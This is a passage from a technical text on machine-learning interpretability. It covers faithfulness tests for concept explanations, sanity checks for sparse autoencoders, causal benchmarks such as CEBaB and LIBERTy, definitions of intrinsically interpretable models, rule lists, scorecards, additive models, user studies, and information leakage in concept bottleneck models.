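An explanation can name the right concepts and still misstate how they combine. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja observe that each method for discovering concepts came with its own test of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the tests. Several tests delete the most important concepts first, and a quick drop in the model's performance counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful. To delete a concept, ACE's test paints the relevant parts of the image grey, while CRAFT's sets the amount of the concept to zero.

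Kumar and Ahuja object that deleting a concept has the same two problems as deleting pixels. First, no replacement value is certain to represent the concept's absence in the network. Zero may not, for example, if the amount of the concept in real images ranges from 3 to 8. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that real images produce.

Other tests use a surrogate to calculate an output from the concepts. In ICE's test, the surrogate reconstructs the activations and runs the rest of the model on them. The completeness test used with ConceptSHAP does the same, but trains a small network to do the reconstruction. Neither test uses the importance scores shown to the user, so wrong scores cannot lower the test result. Kumar and Ahuja also want the surrogate to be simple, because it stands for the reasoning a person would use to get from the explanation to the output, and an explanation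 that needs a neural network for that step leaves out the hard part of the reasoning.

Their own test, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), only multiplies and adds:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image, αᵢₖ is its importance for class i, and ŷᵢ is the surrogate's score for that class. SURF then compares the surrogate with the model over all classes, using the average difference in scores and the probability error

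½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where pᵢ is the model's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the surrogate gives them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. They agree on the top class, but the probability error is 0.5.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the test on explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. In a classifier's final layer, each class score is a weighted sum of activations, so the weights for a class form a perfect explanation, with their direction as the concept and their length as its importance. Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the directions as well. Each cell below gives the share of images on which the surrogate picked the model's top class, followed by the probability error.

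| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | Completeness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| True directions, random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random directions and importances | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's test didn't detect the random importances, and the completeness test rated random concepts far above the perfect explanation. Training the completeness test's small network with a different loss gave about 6% agreement in every row. Only SURF gave worse results at each step. The surrogate reached 97.5% agreement on the top class with random importances, so such agreement can mean very little.

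The probability error also has a weakness. It is nearly as high for true directions with random importances as for explanations with no information. A likely reason is that the random importances can be too small, which shrinks all the class scores and evens out the probabilities, although the right class usually still ranks first. An explanation with its importances on the wrong scale can therefore look almost as unfaithful as one with no information.

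This affects how to read Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark of seven methods, three of which are new. CDISCO finds its directions using singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix. MCD lets one concept span several directions, and HU-MCD adds an image-segmentation model to make the concepts easier to recognise. Each method found five concepts per class for a network that recognises about a hundred kinds of object.

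| Method | Probability error | Agreement on top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method, the sparse autoencoder, misplaced about a fifth of the probability, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. That conclusion may be too harsh for CRAFT. Its importances are shares of variance, which weren't designed to be multiplied by amounts and summed, and its surrogate still picked the right class nine times out of ten. Kumar and Ahuja instead suggest that the results are poor because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, while the surrogate also has to use them on images of everything else. Adding concepts reliably helped only MCD and HU-MCD,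 which improved steadily and then levelled off.

SURF works only at the final layer, where the true relation between activations and output is linear. At earlier layers, a linear surrogate could fail even with the right concepts, because the network is nonlinear. SURF also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the check was the classifier's own weights, which people can't interpret until they know what each direction represents.

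### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder may reproduce activations well without finding the concepts behind them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations with 100 units. They built each activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions, then trained four types of autoencoder to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of concepts per input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered 3 of the 3,200.

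Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so for those Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. They fixed the concept directions at random values, or fixed at random the patterns that activate each concept, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The third kind did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on four common tests:

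| Test | Ordinary | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a language model's descriptions of the concepts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known topic from one concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An autoencoder with more than 70,000 concepts can easily pass the topic test by luck, because some of those concepts will happen to track sentiment or a programming language.

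However, the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves training a lot of freedom in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. Completely fixed random directions reproduced only 0.58 of the variance and scored about 0.6 on changing facts. Both results were clearly worse than with ordinary training, though the fixed directions matched it on detecting topics. The results therefore discredit some of the tests more than others. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The results also do not contradict the sparse autoencoder's first place under SURF, because a set of directions can predict a model's output without being the set from which the model built its activations.

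### Measuring causal effects on text

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a concept is to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes. The result can depend on what else changes with the concept. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) scores a concept by its probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the concept would produce the output in cases that lack both. For the zebra network, this probability is 1 for stripes. For grass, it is 0 if adding grass changes nothing else in the scene. But under a causal model in which grassland attracts zebras, adding grass sometimes adds stripes too, so the probability rises above 0 even though the network doesn't use grass.

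CEBaB keeps everything else fixed. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned. Five others then labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The causal effect of a concept on one review is

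effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f gives the model's probability for each star rating. An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited review, and its error is the average distance between prediction and effect.

A BERT language model trained to predict star ratings raised its prediction by 1.90 stars on average when a review's description of the food was changed from bad to good. Human ratings rose by a similar 1.84 stars. Describing the service as better raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars but human ratings by only 0.98, so the model relied on service more than people did.

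The explanation methods did badly. The best was a baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects, runs the model on it and takes the difference between the two outputs. Only two methods matched it on any measure of distance, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP were not among them. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the baseline was given information about whether the food was to become good or disappear from the review, and TCAV wasn't. TCAV also measures the response to a tiny change in activations, while CEBaB measures the effect of a large change in the text. The result is still evidence against reading a TCAV score as the difference a concept makes.

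CEBaB assumes that a rewritten review is what the customer would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by generating texts from a fully specified causal model. Its three datasets imitate job applicants' personal statements, medical forum posts, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. Equations with random noise determine each person's characteristics, and GPT-4o turns these into text, following a template and a made-up persona. To make a counterfactual, the software changes one characteristic, keeps all the noise values the same, recalculates whatever depends on that characteristic, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona. GPT-4o's random sampling is switched off so that random differences in wording aren't mistaken for effects of the change.

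Toker and colleagues compared eight methods on five models. Besides the error distance, they measured order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on each output. Guessing would be right about half the time. These are the averages for effects on individual texts.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
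| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, with an encoder not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (medical data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

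Matching means finding an existing text that is similar to the original but has the desired concept value. None of the matching methods uses the internals of the model it explains. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV directions, only ranks concepts over a whole dataset. Its order-faithfulness on that task was 0.41, compared with 0.85 for the best matching method.

Toker and colleagues report that counterfactuals written by a language model had outperformed matching on CEBaB. They suggest that language models imitate human edits well, which raises their scores on CEBaB. So the choice of reference can reverse the ranking of methods, even when both references are causal.

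LIBERTy's effects are exact only within the invented world its equations define. The equations draw on published studies and statistics but aren't meant to describe real nurses or applicants, and GPT-4o wrote every text. The effects also include indirect ones. In the job data, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change those parts of the statement. A model that used the qualifications but not gender would still show an effect of gender. This is useful for measuring how a model treats different groups, but CEBaB's edits come closer to testing what the model itself uses.

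Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained on these data, responded less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models did, and they attribute this to the companies' safety training. Their figures for gender and age in the nurse interviews are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4o's response was 0.594 for gender and 0.300 for age, while the causal model's effects were 1.271 and 1.154. For race, however, GPT-4o's response was 0.724, the largest of the five models and well above the causal model's 0.484.

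## What makes a model intrinsically interpretable

Testing a concept explanation can take thousands of rewritten reviews or an invented world. The loan model needs no such test because its formula is its explanation, and anyone can see from it how much a missed payment affects the result. Intrinsically interpretable models are supposed to be understandable in this way by design. Researchers disagree about which models qualify, and the main definitions can classify the same model differently.

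### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He separated three properties:

- simulatability: a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time;
- decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning;
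- algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always reaches a single solution.

The loan model is simulatable because a person can compute its output with three multiplications and a few additions. It is decomposable because each weight is the amount the output changes when a familiar quantity increases by one unit. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on how the lender chose the weights, which the formula doesn't show.

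Lipton argues that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, could be less transparent than a small neural network. He also warns that a weight can seem intuitive but be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

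Some later work uses the terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that people can examine the calculation from input to output, so the term describes the finished model rather than its training. Taken literally, this definition would include any neural network whose parameters are public.

### Rudin's domain constraints

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks there can be no all-purpose definition. For Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this into an optimisation problem:

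minimise average loss(f) + C × penalty(f), subject to constraints on f

The loss measures the model's errors on the training data. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand, and C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to reduce it. A lender might penalise the number of features and require that a missed payment never raises an applicant's credit score. For tables of data, the penalty usually measures the model's size, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Limiting the number of pixels would not make a model that classifies photographs easier to understand.

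This definition is more useful for designing a model than for judging a finished one. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose only constraint is that its output must rise with one variable. Even a billion-parameter network that nobody could read could satisfy that constraint.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

Guide Labs, the developer of a language model called Steerling-8B, published a definition in August 2026 that gives a yes-or-no answer, but only for a stated question. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require someone to specify the attribution, the interventions it should predict, a description of each explained variable and two thresholds, ξ and ζ. The model is then inherently interpretable if its training ensures five conditions:

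- nativeness: the explained variables take part in computing the output;
- agreement: for each intervention, the change implied by the attribution is within ξ of the actual change;
- validity: training prepared the model for interventions of this kind;
- interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate;
- coverage: the explained variables account for at least a share ζ of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

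Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, an attribution may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable even though the label is incomplete.

Whether an attribution satisfies agreement can depend on which interventions are tested. In the earlier example, where the output is v₁ × v₂ and both amounts are 1, occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, which matches the drop in output when either is removed alone. The contributions add up to a predicted drop of 2 when both are removed, but the output falls by only 1. With ξ = 0.5, the attribution satisfies agreement for single removals but not for joint ones.

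The loan model satisfies agreement exactly, since its weights predict the effect of any change to the form. Validity is harder to satisfy, because the training data probably included nobody with no income, no missed payments and no time in a job. Comparisons with an all-zero reference would therefore fail the validity condition, even though anyone can calculate such an applicant's score. Validity matters for neural networks, which have to extrapolate to such inputs, but it seems unnecessary for a formula that people can read.

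Madsen and colleagues stress that their definition guarantees answers only to the specified questions and does not imply that people can understand the whole model.

### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree tests a condition at each branch, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, and gives its output at a leaf. A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that applies decides the output. A decision set is an unordered group of such rules that gives a positive output if any of them applies. Rudin describes a list of three rules, based on age and criminal record, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 inputs.

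A rule's meaning depends on its place in the list. "If income is at least £60,000, approve" covers everyone with that income if it comes first, but not if it follows "if the applicant has missed two payments, refuse". A reader has to remember all the earlier rules, so a long list is harder to understand than its individual rules suggest.

Since the 1980s, most software has built decision trees greedily. It picks the question that best separates the training cases, repeats this within each branch, then prunes branches that add little. It never goes back to replace a bad question. This can fail on problems like the earlier completeness example, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Asking about either feature alone doesn't separate the cases, so a greedy algorithm's selection criterion doesn't favor starting with either, although a tree with four leaves that asks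 about both would classify every case correctly.

Newer algorithms such as GOSDT search for the best tree overall. For classification, GOSDT can minimise

share of training cases misclassified + C × number of leaves

With C = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The penalty also shortens the search. Once the algorithm has found a tree with five leaves and 10% errors, which scores 0.15, it can ignore every tree with 15 or more leaves, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.15.

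Rudin and colleagues compare the two approaches on Monk 2, a classic test dataset. The greedy algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT produced one with nine leaves that classified 73.2% correctly. However, finding the best tree is NP-complete. In 2021, the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes. A feature such as income has to become many yes/no features, one for each possible threshold, which makes the search much larger.

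### The loan model as a points card

A scoring system is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights. Medicine and criminal justice use scoring systems because people can memorise them. Multiplying the loan model's weights by ten turns it into one:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Each full £2,500 of income | +1 |
| Each missed payment | −8 |
| Each full year in the job | +1 |
| **Total needed for approval** | **20** |

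The declined applicant gets 16 points for an income of £40,000, loses 8 for the missed payment and gains 2 for two years in the job. The total is 10, which is 10 too few for approval. If the lender counts only full years in the job, the card makes the same decision as the formula for every applicant, because the points still needed from income are always a whole number and rounding income down makes no difference.

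Few people can divide an income by £2,500 in their heads. An easier card would give one point for each full £10,000 of income and one for every four full years in the job, subtract two for each missed payment, and require five points for approval. But it would reject some applicants who should be approved. An applicant with an income of £48,000, no missed payments and three years in the job scores 0.22 under the formula, which is enough for approval, but gets only four points on the card.

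Rounding a fitted model's weights can therefore make it much worse, so some software searches directly for the best whole-number weights. With ten features and weights from −5 to 5, the search space contains about 26 billion possible scorecards, even before choosing the pass mark.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the weights with curves:

ŷ = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

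Each f is a function of one feature, so it fits on a single plot. A reader finds the applicant's value on each plot, reads off the contributions and adds them up. The loan model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A curve for years in the job could instead rise for ten years and then level off. In a model like the one Barocas and colleagues imagined, which penalises staying in a job too long, the curve would rise and then fall, and the applicant could see the penalty on the plot.

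Explainable boosting machines are a popular type of additive model. Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. The algorithm then cycles through the features many times, adding very small decision trees that each use one feature to correct a little of the remaining error. The sum of a feature's trees is its curve, so a reader never has to look at the trees.

Purely additive models can't represent the effect of features that matter only in combination. In the example where greedy trees fail, both curves would stay flat. Explainable boosting machines can therefore include terms for selected pairs of features, shown as heat maps. They usually stop at pairs because a function of three features is hard to draw.

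A readable model can still be wrong. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care. An additive model shows asthma's contribution separately, so a doctor can question it.

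### Hard cases

A balanced decision tree with a thousand leaves reaches any output in about ten questions, but nobody could keep all 999 of its questions in mind. Lipton notes this difference and suggests that simulatability may refer either to the size of the whole model or to the length of one calculation. For Rudin, whether the tree is interpretable would depend on the user. A lender with a computer might accept it, but a doctor who had to memorise it could not.

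Under the five conditions, the answer depends on how large the changes are. The ten answers on an applicant's path explain why the output stays the same under any change that doesn't affect them. If a change flips one, the path doesn't show where the applicant would end up.

A linear model with ten thousand meaningless inputs fails both simulatability and decomposability. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to calculate a single prediction. But its training may be well understood, and its weights give the exact effect of changing any input. It can satisfy four of the five conditions and fail only interpretation, because nobody can describe what the inputs represent.

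If the three inputs to a short formula, such as a × b + c, are numbers from inside a neural network that nobody understands, anyone can calculate the output in seconds, but the parts have no meaning. This contradicts *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that treats every simulatable model as decomposable. Some tests of decomposability would miss the problem. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured decomposability by asking people how a formula behaves as one variable changes, which they can work out without knowing what the variable stands for.

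The five conditions have a serious gap because they place no limit on size, so they don't distinguish this formula from the enormous linear model. Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts for its model, but participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment predicted a classifier's outputs no better with 32 concepts than with eight.

Attention weights show why taking part in the computation isn't enough. In a language model, they set how much information each word's position takes from the others, and they sum to 1. Suppose three words have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each word has a value of 1, and the output is the weighted average of those values. The output is 1 whatever the weights are, so deleting the word with a weight of 0.7 and rescaling the others changes nothing. The weights therefore satisfy nativeness but fail agreement. Real models have many layers of attention,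 which makes the weights even harder to interpret. Rudin gives a similar example from image classification, in which the attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical, so they can't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

Lipton asked researchers to state which definition they mean whenever they call a model interpretable. The five conditions are the most exact test of whether an explanation is correct, but they also need a limit on size, and only experiments with people can show what it should be.

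### Whether people can use a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. The two-feature model was

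price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, all groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so any difference came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A fifth group had no model.

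People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights, so showing the weights made the larger model harder to simulate. But seeing the simple model's weights didn't make people follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, most people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

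The last two apartments tested whether people noticed mistakes. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for about $650,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and a predicted price of about $1.5 million. People who saw the weights could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000, yet they corrected the invented apartment's price less than people who didn't see them. For the real apartment, the groups' corrections did not differ significantly.

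The later experiments tested how general this harm was.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the invented apartments less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

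Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They also consider anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had just correctly guessed that it would predict too high a price, while people with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the harm returned.

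The results are strong evidence against assuming that visible weights help people catch mistakes, but they cover only one kind of model, one task and people with no special training. The researchers themselves had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Readable models may therefore help an expert with time to look for faults more than a person judging one case after another.

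Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether seeing an additive model's curves makes people more willing to use it. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% did so after seeing its curves and 60.2% without seeing them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

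People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, which averaged 109 bicycles compared with 116 for those who didn't, but this difference too could easily be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not measure how closely anyone studied the curves.

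## Neural networks built with readable parts

The bicycle rental model was readable partly because its inputs, the weather and the time, already had names. Pixels have no such names, so nobody could use a points card for them. Designers have therefore tried a compromise in which an ordinary neural network turns the input into a few features that people can recognise, and a simpler function turns those into the output. The network stays unreadable. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that most research on image models concerns the extracted features and the final classifier, while work on the network that extracts the features is still at an early stage.

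### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older version of this idea and gave it its usual form:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g predicts a value for each concept from the input x, and f predicts the label from those values alone. Koh and colleagues built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also built models to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour.

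Every training example needs concept labels as well as a final label. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the label loss does the same for the final output. There are three ways to combine them:

- independent training fits g to the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concepts;
- sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the values that g predicts;
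- joint training fits both at once by minimising label loss + λ × concept loss.

A large λ keeps each unit close to its concept. A small one lets the units drift towards whatever helps to predict the label.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

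The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. It also made the concepts easier to read from the network. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to the ordinary network, much as TCAV does, the probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is an artefact, she can change that concept's value and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

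The bird results are harder to interpret. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A "corrected" wing colour was therefore the species' typical colour, which helps to reveal the species the model has to predict. They acknowledge that these results are optimistic.

Independent models gained the most from correction, because their f had been trained on true concepts. But one joint model for the X-rays, trained with λ = 0.01, graded knees slightly less accurately after its concepts were corrected, so its concept values must have represented something other than what their names described.

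### Leakage

Suppose a model has a single concept, "bone spur", and counts any value of 0.5 or more as present. All the patients have a spur, but half have severe arthritis and half have mild arthritis. During joint training, g learns to output 0.9 for the severe cases and 0.6 for the mild ones. The function f then computes

score = 10 × value − 7.5

and calls the arthritis severe if the score is above 0. The severe cases score 1.5 and the mild ones −1.5, so every grade is right. Every concept is right too, since 0.9 and 0.6 both read as "present". But a doctor who compares two patients sees the same explanation for opposite grades. If she confirms that a mild patient has a spur by setting 0.6 to 1, the score rises to 2.5 and the model wrongly calls the case severe.

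Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information that the concept itself doesn't contain. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a more worrying example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the value for tumour grade may come to encode signs of it during training. A clinician who corrects the tumour grade then unknowingly changes that information too.

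To measure leakage from the label into concept i, Parisini and colleagues use

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula compares how much information the predicted and true concepts contain about the label. In the bone spur example, the true concept contains none, because everyone has a spur, while the predicted value determines the grade. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum. A related score, ICL, measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

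Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models whose accuracy looked the same until somebody corrected their concepts. The last column below shows how far accuracy after correction fell below that of the same kind of f trained on true concepts.

| Artificial dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correcting every concept |
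|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| | Unbounded scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Across eight test settings, including bird photographs and images of skin lesions, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another test, which predicts the label from only the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If the predicted values of these concepts give better label predictions than the true values, the extra information must have leaked.

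A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052, and an energy-based model had only 0.002. But the energy-based model predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry extra information about the label.

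### Preventing leakage

The most reliable remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Both 0.9 and 0.6 become 1, which removes any signal hidden in the difference. Parisini and colleagues combine rounding with independent training, so that training does not push g to encode the label either. Their leakage scores for such models were indistinguishable from zero.

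Other remedies work less well. Raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and at values above about 10 the model may fail to learn the label or may leak more. Using probabilities instead of unbounded scores leaves less room for a hidden signal. A more flexible f can also help, though a linear f is easier to read. When a linear f can't express the true relation between concepts and label, training can push g to encode the label in its output. In seven of nine comparisons, leakage was higher when the true relation was nonlinear and f was linear.

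Missing concepts are the most serious problem. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. They advise designers to check first whether any function can predict the label well from the true concepts. If none can and no more concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model.

Many designers would rather keep the accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass a weighted mixture of them to f. A vector can hold far more information than a single number, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks because they tend to amplify leakage. The models' designers found that accuracy on the birds hardly changed when they removed up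 to 90% of the attributes, as Parisini and colleagues point out. If a model does about as well with a tenth of its concepts, those concepts are a poor explanation of its predictions.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real datasets nearly always lack some important concept, so a model that can't leak will be too inaccurate to use. He argues that the aim should be benign leakage, in which the extra information stays out of the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this, he adds a third loss, the label loss with every concept set to its true value. This trains f to use corrected concepts but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the model could store the same information again in a part that corrections don't change. He suspects that training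 tends to avoid such duplication because using the corrected values is simpler to learn.

He tested the idea on the birds, using only 22 attributes. One model had 22 concept units plus 500 units that could encode anything. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. It predicted the concepts about as well as that model, and its accuracy improved when the predicted concepts were corrected. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two copies of the model without extra units (4.5). Without the third loss, only 2.0 matched.

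This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent correction, but weaker evidence that the model is interpretable, because the five largest weights may account for little of the output. If each of the 500 free units contributed 0.02 to a species' score, together they would contribute 10.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. But the output of a model without leakage depends only on its 22 concept values, so those values do explain its predictions, including the mistakes. They don't explain why the bird really belongs to its species, but that is separate from explaining the prediction. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain, and someone who reads only the concepts can't tell what that information is. This may not matter to a birdwatcher, but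 it should matter to someone refused a loan, because the free units could encode race.

Correcting concepts can also improve a model's output for the wrong reason. Concept embedding models receive corrected concepts during training, and Parisini and colleagues suspected that the models learn to store extra information about the label in whichever vector the correction selects. The correction would then improve the output by revealing the label, whatever the concept meant. They found this effect on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

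### Whether "what if" has a single answer

Koh and colleagues correct a value inside the model and leave everything else unchanged. A person who asks "what if she had smiled?" may also want to include the changes a smile makes to the rest of the face. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, show that concept-based models may have no single answer when the question includes those changes.

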